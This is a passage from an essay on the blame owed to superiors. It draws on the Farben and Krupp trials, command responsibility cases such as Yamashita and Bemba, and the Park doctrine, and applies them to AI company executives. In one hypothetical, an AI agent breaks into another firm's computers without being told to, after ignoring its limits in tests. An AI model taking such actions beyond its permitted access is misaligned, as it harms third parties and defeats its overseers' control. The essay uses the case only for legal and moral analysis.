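That precedent supports a broader rule than Hebert needed, because it would also cover directors who were only negligent. The members who ran drug sales or handled patents may have known much less about Auschwitz than ter Meer did. Hebert treated guilt as shared by the whole board, but he wrote that it varied with each man's functions and that mitigating circumstances should affect each punishment. That approach seems better than a choice between convicting directors as if they were Ambros and clearing them completely.

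In a separate opinion on the charges of aggressive war, Hebert agreed with the acquittals, but they troubled him. He doubted that a court could properly have acquitted one person who had known everything that people at Farben knew between them and had done everything that Farben did. The acquittals are an example of Thompson's problem of many hands. Dividing the work also divided the knowledge, and the prosecution could not prove that any one defendant knew enough to be convicted.

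### Why the Krupp judges rejected necessity

A different tribunal judged twelve Krupp officials on 31 July 1948, the day after the Farben sentences. Krupp had forced about 100,000 people to work in its German plants, according to Vanderbilt University. The officials also pleaded necessity, but the judges rejected the plea entirely. They convicted eleven officials for their part in the forced labour and acquitted Karl Pfirsch.

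One of the judges' reasons was a "flat contradiction" in the defence (in a passage reproduced by Mazal Library). The defendants said that they had to obey the state's directives or suffer grievous harm, but also that they had repeatedly broken those directives, and even defied the Gestapo, to make the workers' lives easier. As an example, the judges cited a Krupp doctor who did not want to obey a Gestapo order to interfere with the pregnancies of women from the east.

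The argument is good but not conclusive, since a person may risk a small act of disobedience and still reasonably fear an open refusal. It also applies to Farben. When the Gestapo decided to hang five Russians at Farben's Bitterfeld works, the plant's management protested and withheld its cooperation. The Farben judges counted this in favour of the plant's leader, Ernst Bürgin, although he was away at the time. The episode also suggests that managers could sometimes refuse to cooperate and survive.

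Alfried Krupp, whose father Gustav had led the company until 1943 but was unfit for trial, received twelve years. Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials* gives the same sentence for Erich Müller, ten years each for Eduard Houdremont and Friedrich Janssen, nine for Max Ihn and Karl Eberhardt, seven for Ewald Löser and six for Heinrich Korschan. The lowest sentence was nearly three years, according to the law report *United States v Krupp*. Some defendants were also guilty of plunder, so the sentences do not reflect only the judges' rejection of the necessity defence. Still, a Farben plant leader who knowingly used forced workers would have had good reason to fear the judges who tried Krupp.

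AI executives sometimes say that competition leaves them no choice about what to build or when to release it. This plea is much weaker than the industrialists', because an executive who delays a release risks losing market share and perhaps the job, but not being sent to a concentration camp. Hebert's point about production targets also applies here, since a company that chose its own release date can't claim the date was forced on it. A company that lobbied against rules that would have slowed its competitors too helped create the pressure it complains of.

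### Were the tribunals too lenient?

Some of the Farben sentences were so short that the defendants had already served them when the tribunal adjourned. Kugler and Max Ilgner, a board member sentenced to three years for plunder, left prison at that point. In Hamburg two years earlier, Weinbacher had been hanged on weaker evidence of knowledge than the Nuremberg judges had against ter Meer.

Part of the explanation for the short sentences is unobjectionable. The Flick judges argued, in a passage on Mazal Library, that earlier detention should count towards a sentence, since the authorities had held some defendants without telling them the charges. Every Farben defendant who received five years or less was convicted only of plunder. Taking over a company by threats is a serious wrong, but a short sentence for it doesn't show that the judges took slave labour lightly.

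The sentences for Auschwitz are harder to defend. The five men received between six and eight years for a project on which prisoners worked until they collapsed, under threat of the gas chamber. The majority mentioned in Farben's favour that it had provided hot soup and extra clothing at its own expense and had not deliberately pursued an inhumane policy. Hebert replied that the soup was thin and watery, that the winter coats arrived only in 1944, and that Farben's drive for speed had indirectly caused thousands of deaths. If he was right about the facts, eight years was lenient even for someone who never wanted a prisoner to die.

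A separate complaint is that the convicted men were released early. Almost all the Krupp sentences were later commuted, according to USHMM's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #10*. A commutation can correct an excessive punishment, and the presiding judge at the Krupp trial had disagreed with his colleagues about the sentences. But early release does not change what a man knew or did, so the original findings are a better guide to his blame than his release date.

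The more serious criticism is that the Farben judges rewarded directors for not finding out. They acquitted members of the technical committee partly because each knew little about the others' plants, which was a result of how Farben had chosen to organise itself. Friedrich Jähne, the company's leading engineer, had visited the Auschwitz site, and his own son testified that the prisoners there were treated worst of all. The tribunal convicted Jähne of plunder but not of using slave labour. Hebert also noted that some defendants had ordered important company records destroyed, which probably deprived the prosecution of evidence.

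The majority reasonably replied that a criminal court must not assume defendants knew of crimes merely because they held important posts. It did not accept every claim of ignorance, and it rejected ter Meer's. It also gave credit for acting on suspicion. Three directors faced charges because SS doctors had infected camp prisoners with typhus to test Farben's drugs. The judges acquitted them partly because Farben had stopped sending drugs to the doctors as soon as it suspected them of misconduct.

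That last finding gives moral critics a fairer standard than automatically condemning or excusing directors. Directors need not know everything, but once they have reason to worry, they should ask questions and be ready to withhold money or approval until they get an answer. The members of the technical committee had heard that concentration camp prisoners were building the plant the committee was funding. That was a very strong reason to ask, even if they knew nothing about who had requested the prisoners.

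## Military and civilian superiors who failed to act, and what their cases mean for AI executives

The Farben judges acquitted directors who had funded the Auschwitz plant because nobody had proved that they knew enough about it. Military law is stricter with a superior who fails to find out. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior who did not stop or punish crimes can be guilty over them even if he neither ordered nor helped with them.

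*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) sets out the doctrine's three elements. The superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime. He must have known, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit it or had already done so. He must also have failed to take "necessary and reasonable measures" to stop the crime or punish the culprits. Rank is often good evidence of control, but it isn't itself an element.

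Courts developed these rules for massacres and mass rape. The rules can also help in judging lesser wrongs, because they separate what a superior could do from what he knew and what he did about it.

### Yamashita and the duty to control

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines during the last year of the Second World War. An American military commission charged him with disregarding his duty to control his troops, thereby "permitting them to commit" atrocities. The prosecution listed 123 items, the first of which was a deliberate plan to exterminate much of the population of Batangas Province, where the troops killed or brutally mistreated more than 25,000 unarmed civilians. His lawyers objected that the charge did not accuse him of committing or directing any of these acts.

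The commission convicted him anyway, and the case reached the US Supreme Court as *In re Yamashita* (1946). The majority held that a commander has a duty to take the measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect prisoners and civilians. They reasoned that the laws of war would largely fail to protect them if the commander of an invading army could neglect this duty without punishment. They did not weigh the evidence against Yamashita.

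The Americans executed Yamashita. Justice Frank Murphy had argued in dissent that the charge amounted to a "crime of inefficiency". In his view, American forces had done everything possible to cut Yamashita's communications and break up his army, and then condemned him for losing control of it. The commission considered the American advance and the poor state of his troops, but concluded that he still had not done what the circumstances required.

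Murphy and the majority were closer on the principle than their language suggests. The majority limited the duty to measures within the commander's power, and Murphy agreed that a commander could be punished for a clear and unlawful failure to prevent atrocities. They differed over whether Yamashita had enough power left for his failure to be a crime, a question the majority left to the commission. The case is therefore good authority that the duty exists, but it helps little in judging how much blame Yamashita deserved.

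The excuse Murphy offered for Yamashita also depends on who destroyed the superior's control. In Yamashita's case, an enemy did. A superior who takes on more people than his managers can supervise, or who abolishes the office that used to report problems, has caused the disorder himself.

### Rank, influence and effective control

In the High Command case, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and thirteen other senior German officers in 1947–48. The judges rejected the charge of aggressive war against all of them because, according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law-Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), the officers, "however high their rank", were not on the policy-making level. For war crimes and crimes against humanity, the judges examined each man's status and functions in the army and assigned different degrees of culpability.

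The tribunal was also lenient about orders from above. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) reports that the tribunal held a field commander criminally responsible for issuing an order only if the order was obviously criminal or the prosecution showed that he knew it was. He did not have to draw fine legal distinctions about his superiors' orders.

The test of power over policy makes sense for a decision to invade a country, which a general may have no part in. It would be a bad universal rule, since everyone below the top could say that somebody else made the policy. The officers could not use that excuse for crimes committed by troops they commanded. A person's influence varies from one act to the next, as it did for Drosihn, the technician in the Zyklon B trial. The head of a testing team at an AI company may have no say over which governments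 the company sells to, but complete control over whether the team reports its results honestly.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) made effective control the central test in its 1998 Čelebići judgment, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia. It convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated local forces but did not control the camp. Effective control, in the definition later courts adopted, is the material ability to prevent or punish crimes or to refer them to the authorities. A title is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove that someone had this ability.

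The definition excludes some people with considerable influence. Miroslav Kvočka worked at the Omarska camp, where detainees reported that he sometimes ordered other guards to perform tasks. In a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, the judges said that he "clearly had broad authority and influence within the camp". But they found no credible evidence that he had effective control over the guards who committed the crimes, and the prosecution had not fully established which of his subordinates committed which crimes.

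A person without control can still deserve moral blame, since even an employee without authority can object, as Drosihn claimed to have done. But if Kvočka had only influence, his silence would usually deserve less blame than the silence of a superior who could have ended the crimes with an order.

### What a superior must know

The charge against Yamashita did not specify what he knew. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions was more exact about knowledge. It applied to superiors who knew that a subordinate was committing a breach or was going to, and to those who had information that should have enabled them to conclude this.

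The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets different standards for military commanders and civilian superiors. Under Article 28, a military commander is responsible if he knew or "should have known" that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes. A civilian superior is responsible only if he knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. The crimes must also have concerned activities within the civilian's effective responsibility and control. *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* describes the difference in required mental state as the core of the statute's two-part approach.

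Suppose security guards at a mine are beating villagers, and the manager receives a note about "trouble at the north gate". A military commander who got such a note about his soldiers should probably ask what kind of trouble. The civilian manager can ignore it without becoming criminally responsible, because the note does not clearly indicate a crime. If he then ignores a second note that names the guards and their victims, he meets the civilian standard for criminal responsibility.

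Conscious disregard resembles recklessness, and "should have known" resembles negligence. ICC judges have disagreed about what "should have known", the military standard, requires. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the judges who confirmed the charges said that commanders must actively seek information about their troops, even without any sign of wrongdoing. On appeal, Judges Van den Wyngaert and Morrison thought that the commander must at least be aware that something is going on. Their version is closer to recklessness, and it would excuse a commander who never asked about his troops' conduct and heard nothing about it.

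The usual argument for a stricter military standard is that commanders lead people the army has armed and trained to use violence. This argument depends on the danger of the work much more than on military status. A tea merchant can reasonably assume that his clerks aren't killing anyone. An executive who tells governments that her company's product could cause a catastrophe has less reason to assume the same of her staff, at least in the work she considers dangerous. Imprisoning her for negligence would be harsh, but people can fairly blame her for it.

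Under the civilian standard, an executive also benefits from arranging not to receive clear information. If she sees only a page of green and amber boxes, her reports may never "clearly indicate" a wrong. As with the Farben directors, a moral critic should ask who designed the reporting system and whether anyone had told the executive that it hid problems.

### What a superior must do: the Bemba case

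Bemba led the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC) and sent troops to the neighbouring Central African Republic in October 2002 to support its president. Over the next four and a half months, some of these troops murdered, raped and robbed civilians. The ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018) records that the trial judges convicted Bemba as the troops' commander in March 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years.

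The trial judges found that Bemba had extensive control. He controlled the MLC's money, could set up inquiries and courts-martial, and eventually ordered the troops home. He had also taken some action against the crimes, including an inquiry under a Colonel Mondonga that led to a case file on a lieutenant and several other soldiers accused of pillaging. But the judges found that the investigators had not questioned suspects about murder or pursued reports of rape. They concluded that Bemba's measures fell far short of what he could have done, and that he had acted mainly to protect the MLC's image.

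In June 2018 the ICC's Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority first ruled that many of the crimes were outside the charges, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillage. It then held that the trial judges had made serious errors in deciding that he had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against the remaining crimes.

The majority explained that "all" measures does not mean every conceivable measure. Commanders may weigh costs and benefits and choose the measure that least disrupts their operations, as long as they can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. To avoid judging with hindsight, judges must identify specific steps that a reasonably diligent commander in comparable circumstances would have taken, rather than simply list the crimes beside everything the commander might have tried.

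The majority thought that the trial judges had neglected the difficulties of a remote commander with troops in a foreign country, where investigators needed local officials' help with access, language and finding witnesses. The trial judges had also said that Bemba made no effort to refer the allegations to the country's authorities, but they had not addressed his claim that he wrote to its prime minister asking for an international inquiry. The majority also thought they had given too much weight to his motives. A commander must genuinely try to prevent or punish crimes, but he can do so while also wanting to protect his troops' reputation.

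In a passage reproduced in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), the majority added that a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must leave it free to do its work, and should not be blamed merely because the inquiry does that work badly.

Most of these principles are fair, but the majority's application of them is less convincing. Two of Bemba's commissions operated inside the Central African Republic at the height of the campaign, so distance did not prevent him from investigating. He could also have brought the troops home sooner. *Making sense of command responsibility*, an article hosted by Amnesty International's Dutch section, objects that the trial judgment does not clearly support the claim that Bemba's motives coloured the judges' whole assessment, and that the majority did not address problems with its argument about remote command. The two dissenting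 judges would have upheld the conviction (ICC, 2018).

The acquittal also depended on how closely an appeal court should re-examine a trial. An expert on the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* (2019) notes that the majority applied a de novo standard, meaning it looked at the matter afresh. The majority mostly identified faults in the trial judges' reasoning, which does not establish that Bemba did enough. A moral critic can accept the acquittal and still question why he did not send investigators to ask about the rapes.

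### Musema, the director of a tea factory

The case of Alfred Musema, a Rwandan civil servant, comes closest to a company setting. According to the Rwanda tribunal's (ICTR) case summary, a presidential decree made him director of the Gisovu Tea Factory, a public enterprise, in 1984. By 1993 the factory was among the most successful in the country.

During the 1994 genocide, Musema led attacks on Tutsi refugees in the nearby hills. He arrived with a rifle, and factory vehicles brought some of the attackers, including employees in blue uniforms with the factory's name on them. On 13 May he helped lead an attack on Muyira Hill, where 40,000 people had taken refuge and thousands died. In January 2000 the tribunal convicted him of genocide and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to life imprisonment, according to the International Crimes Database's *Alfred Musema v. The Prosecutor*.

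The judges found him guilty both for what he did himself and as the superior of the employees who took part. In the ICTR's *Legal Findings*, they held that he had legal and actual power over the employees. Because he was present at the attacks, they inferred that he knew, or had reason to know, what his employees were about to do. He did not try to stop them, and he encouraged them by taking part.

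His power was that of an ordinary employer. He could appoint and dismiss staff, and the judges reasoned that he could have removed, or threatened to remove, employees who took part in crimes. This is a significant extension of a doctrine that began with generals, because nearly every chief executive has the same power. The judges did insist on a connection with the workforce. They refused to hold Musema responsible as a superior for a gang rape on Muyira Hill, because the prosecution had not alleged that any of the attackers worked for him. (The Appeals Chamber later overturned his own conviction for that rape on new evidence.)

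The Musema case is nevertheless a weak precedent for executives who stay in their offices. Musema was at the scene with a rifle, so the judges never had to decide how much a distant director should have found out. His guilt as a superior added little to his guilt as an accomplice and leader of the killers. It is also unclear whether the Rome Statute would produce the same result, because it holds a civilian superior responsible only for subordinates' crimes that concerned activities within his effective responsibility and control. Killing refugees was not part of the tea factory's business, although the uniforms and vehicles suggest that Musema had used the factory's resources for the killings.

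### Guilty of murder, or guilty of neglect?

Lawyers disagree about whether a superior who fails to act is guilty of his subordinates' crime or of a separate offence, dereliction of duty. On the first view, a commander who ignores murders is convicted of murder. On the second, he is convicted of dereliction, and the murders show how serious it was.

The Rome Statute's wording favours the first view. It makes superiors responsible "for crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court", and dereliction is not one of the crimes it lists. Bemba was accordingly sentenced to 18 years for murder, rape and pillage. The Rwanda Supreme Court's *Prosecution v. Habyarabatuma* (2015) is closer to the second view. It bases command responsibility on the superior's failure in his duty, not on the subordinates' crime. Several ICTY judges tried to compromise by saying that a commander is responsible "for" the crimes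 only in the sense that, because they were committed, he is responsible for his own failure to act.

The main argument for the separate offence is that a conviction should fit what the person did and thought. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, but a commander might be convicted of it because he carelessly failed to notice what his soldiers intended. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška complained that this turns a negligent omission into an intentional crime. Courts could avoid the problem without a new offence by requiring proof of greater fault. In Bemba's appeal, Judge Eboe-Osuji treated command responsibility as a kind of accomplice liability, and thought a commander was liable only if he had connived at the crimes or condoned them.

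If a captain learns on Tuesday of a murder that his men committed on Monday, his failure to punish them cannot have caused it. Convicting him of the murder seems wrong, even if his silence makes further murders more likely. The ICTY judges in Čelebići concluded from such cases that command responsibility does not require causation. The dereliction view offers a simpler explanation, that the captain failed in a separate duty to punish.

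The choice between the views affects the sentence. If the captain is guilty of murder, a judge starts from the punishment for murder and may reduce it because he was only careless. If he is guilty of dereliction, the judge starts from the gravity of the neglect, and can distinguish a missed report from months of deliberate inaction. The second approach could produce trivial sentences for people who let massacres continue, but a legislature could guard against this by setting a high maximum for the worst cases. A commander who deliberately lets his men kill may also be guilty of aiding and abetting them.

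The dereliction view is better for grading moral blame. Suppose two executives ignore the same warning about the same kind of misconduct. At one company the misconduct injures hundreds of people, while at the other a junior employee happens to stop it before anyone is hurt. Both executives neglected their duty to the same degree. Critics who look only at the harm will be too kind to the second executive, and may learn nothing about why the first one failed.

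### Applying the elements to a chief executive

Imagine that two managers at an AI company falsify the results of a legally required safety test so that the company can release a model on time. The model then injures people in a way an honest test would have predicted. The managers have committed fraud, but what does the chief executive deserve?

She almost certainly had effective control. She could have dismissed the managers, as Musema could have dismissed his employees, and she could have postponed the release. A scientist whom everyone at the company admires might have had great influence over the managers but, like Kvočka, no power to discipline them. A founder who has given up every title could still have effective control if the staff obey the founder's instructions. The Rwandan court accepted that a person can be responsible as a commander without any official appointment.

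Leaders of large organisations exercise control mostly indirectly. Judges Van den Wyngaert and Morrison argued that the duty to prevent crimes rests primarily on low-ranking commanders, and that those at the top will generally be liable only if they failed to supervise the commanders below them. The chief executive of a company of several thousand people can't check each test result, but she can confirm that the head of testing does, that his bonus doesn't depend on the release date, and that his staff can come to her if he is the problem.

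Her knowledge is harder to establish. If an engineer sent her the original test logs and pointed out that the published figures were different, and she did nothing, she consciously disregarded clear information. If she heard only that the team was under pressure and had finished surprisingly fast, she probably did not meet the civilian standard, although a careful executive would have asked how they managed it. She is at least reckless in the first case and perhaps negligent in the second, so a critic should blame her considerably more in the first.

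On the reasoning in the Bemba judgment, it would have been enough for her to postpone the release for two weeks while an outside laboratory repeated the test, if she could reasonably expect the repeat test to expose the fraud. She did not have to close the company or cancel the model. It would not matter that she also wanted to avoid a scandal, and she would not be to blame merely because the laboratory then made an honest mistake.

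But an executive usually decides what an inquiry may examine. If she asked the laboratory to review the company's "testing culture" and not the suspicious figures, she would have set the inquiry's limits herself. She would also have fewer excuses than Bemba, because her investigators could read the company's records on site, while his needed foreign officials to help them find witnesses.

Legally, the comparison between these superiors and AI executives is only an analogy. The ICC tries genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so a falsified safety test would fall outside its jurisdiction. Domestic law sometimes holds executives liable in other ways. Under the Park doctrine in American food and drug law, for example, they can be guilty of violations they had the power to prevent. Command responsibility also does not cover harm by strangers. If criminals use a company's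 model to break into a hospital, they are not the chief executive's subordinates, and any blame she bears depends on how she helped them or what precautions she neglected.

### When the subordinate is an AI agent

The doctrine is also harder to apply when an AI agent commits the wrong, because the agent is not a legal person. Suppose the company gives an agent access to its computers, and the agent breaks into another firm's system without anyone telling it to. A human employee who did that would probably be committing a crime, and the executive's failure to supervise him would fit the doctrine easily.

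Coco identifies two obstacles to applying command responsibility when a machine causes the harm. The doctrine presupposes a human subordinate, and controlling a weapon or an algorithm is a different kind of relation from commanding people. It also presupposes that the subordinate committed a crime, which requires a state of mind that the law does not attribute to machines. In his example, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and it destroys a school. It is unclear whether the doctrine would apply to the general, although he ignored the kind of warning that the doctrine is meant to make commanders heed. It could still apply if human subordinates misused the weapon and he failed to stop them.

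Scharf and Bazzy's *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2026) proposes that courts treat military AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's traditional duties are to train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline those who commit them. With an AI system, training would mean designing and testing it to comply with the laws of war, and intervening would mean monitoring it and being able to stop it. Discipline would apply to the humans responsible, since there is no point in punishing software. Commanders would also have to seek out reasonably available information and could not blindly accept the system's recommendations.

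Their main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. They cite press reports that it initially flagged as many as 37,000 men and was wrong about up to 10 percent of its targets. A commander who knows of such an error rate and approves hundreds of recommendations without checking them can be practically certain that some are wrong, even if he does not know which, so he cannot claim ignorance. The same reasoning applies to a civilian company that knows how often its product fails and sells it to millions of people. Whether the failures are wrongful still depends on how serious they are, what the alternative was, and whether users understood the risk.

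Scharf and Bazzy go further, describing developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders because each exercises authority over some layer of the system. They are right that a programmer who sets a threshold can have more effect on who dies than the officer who presses a button. But the ICTY had good reason to distinguish influence from effective control, since a programmer who left the project a year ago cannot stop a strike today. If everyone who shaped the system is its commander, a doctrine meant for the powerful will also apply to the junior engineer who labelled the training data. We can blame her for careless labelling without treating her as a commander.

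The proposal does not really solve the second of Coco's problems either. Scharf and Bazzy themselves say AI systems lack agency and intent, so a digital subordinate cannot commit the crime for which its commander is supposed to be responsible. Some other scholars favour strict liability, which would make commanders answer for a system's failures regardless of fault, but Scharf and Bazzy reject it. Coco thinks lawmakers could choose it, but that reading it into existing law would be a stretch.

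The dereliction view works better because it makes the offence a failure to take feasible precautions, so a court doesn't have to pretend that a machine had a guilty mind. Coco suggests that command responsibility could develop into a duty to take such precautions, and that this duty would apply even where AI systems are involved, though this might require substantial changes to the law. A court could then ask what the executive knew about the agent's earlier behaviour, who could have shut the agent off, and why nobody did.

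Replacing an employee with an AI agent should not by itself reduce the executive's blame. She can usually rely on human staff to know that burglary is wrong and to fear prison. She has less reason to rely on an agent in that way, especially if it has ignored its limits in tests. However, the agent may be harder to predict. That excuses her for a surprising failure, but not for a repeat of one her staff have reported to her.

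### Duties under state AI laws

New laws on the most advanced AI systems mostly impose duties on companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The company pays any fines, which can reach a million dollars per violation. New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on developers. Neither law makes a chief executive criminally responsible for failing to control her staff or her company's AI agents.

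The California law may still make it harder for executives to plead ignorance. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report certain dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director need not be shared with that person. An executive who received a clear warning in a quarterly report and did not follow it up could hardly claim that she had not been told.

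## Responsibility by power to prevent: the Park case and the sweatshop campaigns

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, an executive can be guilty of an offence that nobody told her about if she had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to do so. Command responsibility likewise depends on what a superior could actually do (effective control), but the prosecution must also prove that he knew or ought to have known of the crimes.

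The doctrine began with the prosecution of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label, and its president, Dotterweich. The charges covered two shipments of mislabelled drugs and one of adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. An appeal court overturned the verdict, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

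The majority reasoned that people who buy medicine can't check it for themselves, so Congress had put the risk on those who could at least find out the rules before shipping it. Everyone with "a responsible share" in the shipment was guilty, even if they didn't know they were doing wrong. The judges thought it futile to define which employees had such a share, and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, trial judges and juries. They also repeated an old rule that everyone responsible for a misdemeanour is equally guilty, which meant that a court could distinguish between a president and a foreman only in sentencing.

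Justice Frank Murphy dissented, as he did again three years later in the Yamashita case. He objected that nobody had shown that Dotterweich even knew of the shipments. He wrote that guilt is personal and that the government was imputing it to Dotterweich because of his position.

### A supermarket president and his warehouses

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found mouse droppings in the meat room and a hole that a rodent had chewed in a bale of lime jelly. The FDA wrote to Park again. He consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned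 in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but some of the food was still contaminated.

Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination he admitted that largely the same people were in charge of sanitation in both cities, and that the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

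In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three. It held that managers with authority over food have a duty to find and correct violations and, above all, to set up measures that prevent them. The prosecution has a case if it shows that a manager had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and did not. It need not prove that he intended the violation or knew about it. The precedents the Court cited included the 1904 decision about a Colorado cotton mill that Judge Hebert had used against the Farben directors.

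A manager who claims he was powerless must produce some evidence of it, but the prosecution still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent the violation. Park never asked the trial judge to instruct the jury on this defence, and it would probably have failed. The Court remarked that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to prevent basic hygiene failures in 16 warehouses.

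Justice Potter Stewart dissented over the jury instructions. The trial judge had told the jurors to convict if Park had "a responsible relation to the situation", and left them to decide what that meant. Stewart argued that this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty. He accepted that the prosecution did not have to prove knowledge, but he thought the jury should have to find at least negligence before convicting.

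Moral arguments about executives often confuse two meanings of "responsible", "in charge" and "at fault". Park agreed in court that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company". A leader who says this is taking responsibility in the easy way that Thompson describes, and it doesn't show that he did anything wrong. The first FDA letter is better evidence of fault, because it reached Park a year and a half before the Baltimore inspection, and a careful president would have sent somebody to look at the other warehouses. He was probably negligent, but anyone who walked past the droppings every morning and said nothing was more to blame.

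### From small fines to prison

Dotterweich paid $500 on each of three counts and received 60 days of probation. Such light penalties make it easier to accept a conviction without proof of knowledge, but the statute allows up to a year in prison for a first offence. According to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Intensifies Pressure Against Corporate Executives in Off-Label Marketing Arena* (2007), the FDA had in practice used the doctrine only against managers who had received a warning or otherwise knew of the violation. The FDA was thus adding a requirement of fault that the Supreme Court had left out.

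The hardest recent test of the Park doctrine was the prosecution of Jack DeCoster, who owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs gave an estimated 56,000 people salmonella poisoning. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. The plea agreements stated that they had not known the eggs were contaminated when the company shipped them. But tests of the hens and barns had come back positive increasingly often since 2006, and the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010. FDA inspectors found manure piled to the rafters of one building, and employees had bribed a government inspector to release substandard eggs. The judge sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

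In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the prison terms by two votes to one. Judge Gruender, whose vote was needed for the majority, wrote separately that *Park* requires negligence. In his view, imprisoning an officer merely because a subordinate broke the law would raise serious constitutional problems, but the DeCosters were negligent themselves. The dissenting judge thought prison was unconstitutional here because neither man had a guilty mind. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, as Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari* reported.

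The limit suggested in DeCoster comes from a concurring opinion, and it did not help the DeCosters. It is still a sensible limit. On Gruender's reading, power to prevent gives an officer the duty to use it, and the officer is guilty for having been careless about that duty. That is close to an ordinary moral judgement, unlike guilt from authority alone.

Prosecutors still use the doctrine, though rarely. Shaun Thaxter, former chief executive of the drug company Indivior, received six months in prison in 2020 over the marketing of an opioid-based treatment (Ropes & Gray, *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea*, 2020). An executive order of May 2025 declares that strict-liability offences are "generally disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement instead (Federal Register, 2025). National Law Review's *Trump Administration Takes Aim Regulatory Overcriminalization*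 suggests that the order may weaken the Park doctrine. Its effect is uncertain because it concerns regulations that carry criminal penalties, while Park's offence is in a statute.

Criminal sentences in this field are a poor guide to blame. Magellan Diagnostics hid a fault that made its devices underestimate the lead in the blood of thousands of children and other patients. Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow*, treats its executives' prosecution as a continued use of the Park doctrine, but the chief executive, Amy Winslow, pleaded guilty to a felony because she knew about the fault. She received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts (*Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements*). The DeCosters received prison terms although they did not know that their eggs were contaminated.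 The judges and harms differed, but ranking these executives by their sentences would reverse their ranking by mental state.

### What the sweatshop campaigns asked of people who broke no rule

Acme had broken a statute, but many of the people whom campaigners against sweatshops wanted to persuade had done nothing illegal. Neither a student who buys a university sweatshirt nor the shop assistant who sells it sets the hours at the factory where it was sewn.

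In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Iris Marion Young (2006) built a theory of responsibility around such cases, contrasting two models. Under the liability model, blame falls on whoever caused a harm, and Young kept it for people such as a factory owner who locks the fire exits. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions help sustain the social processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change those processes. It is a responsibility for what they do next and does not imply guilt for what has already happened. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes it as a political responsibility, distinct from a moral or legal one. Shoppers can have it even though they do nothing morally wrong in buying the clothes. To fulfil it, the philosopher Susan Erck explains, they have to go beyond scrupulous shopping and join others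 in collective action.

Young thought people's responsibilities differ and proposed four things to consider: a person's power over the process, the privilege they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, meaning their access to groups that can act together.

An AI company could face a similar problem. Suppose it buys labelled training data from agencies abroad that pay people very little to read violent text all day. The agencies obey local law, and all the company's rivals use them too. The example assumes the arrangement is unjust.

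The chief executive has by far the most power over how the data labellers are treated. She can write a minimum wage into the contracts and pay for it. A senior researcher can tell her that the project needs less of this data, or better-treated people to label it, and will probably be listened to. The intern can do little more than mention the problem to colleagues.

The researcher is much closer to the chief executive in privilege. In early 2025 a venture capitalist wrote in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that standout AI researchers were receiving $5 million or more a year. Young counts privilege because she thinks people who have gained a lot from an arrangement can usually give up some of what they gained without hardship. That is true of this researcher, whatever her job title, but not of the intern, who gains a line on a CV and could lose the money needed for rent.

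Ordering people by their interest in change would nearly reverse their order by rank. The labellers have the strongest interest, and Young held that victims share the responsibility for ending an injustice, partly because outsiders who act without them often get things wrong. An intern on a short agency contract might have something in common with the labellers, while the chief executive's interest is in cheap data. Interest is a reasonable guide to who should be involved in a reform, but it would be a grotesque scale of blame because it would put the labellers near the top.

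The chief executive has collective ability because she already runs an organisation and can approach other companies through a trade body. The researcher's collective ability depends on her colleagues, who are hard to replace and could press the demand together. If they write a letter, an intern can sign it too.

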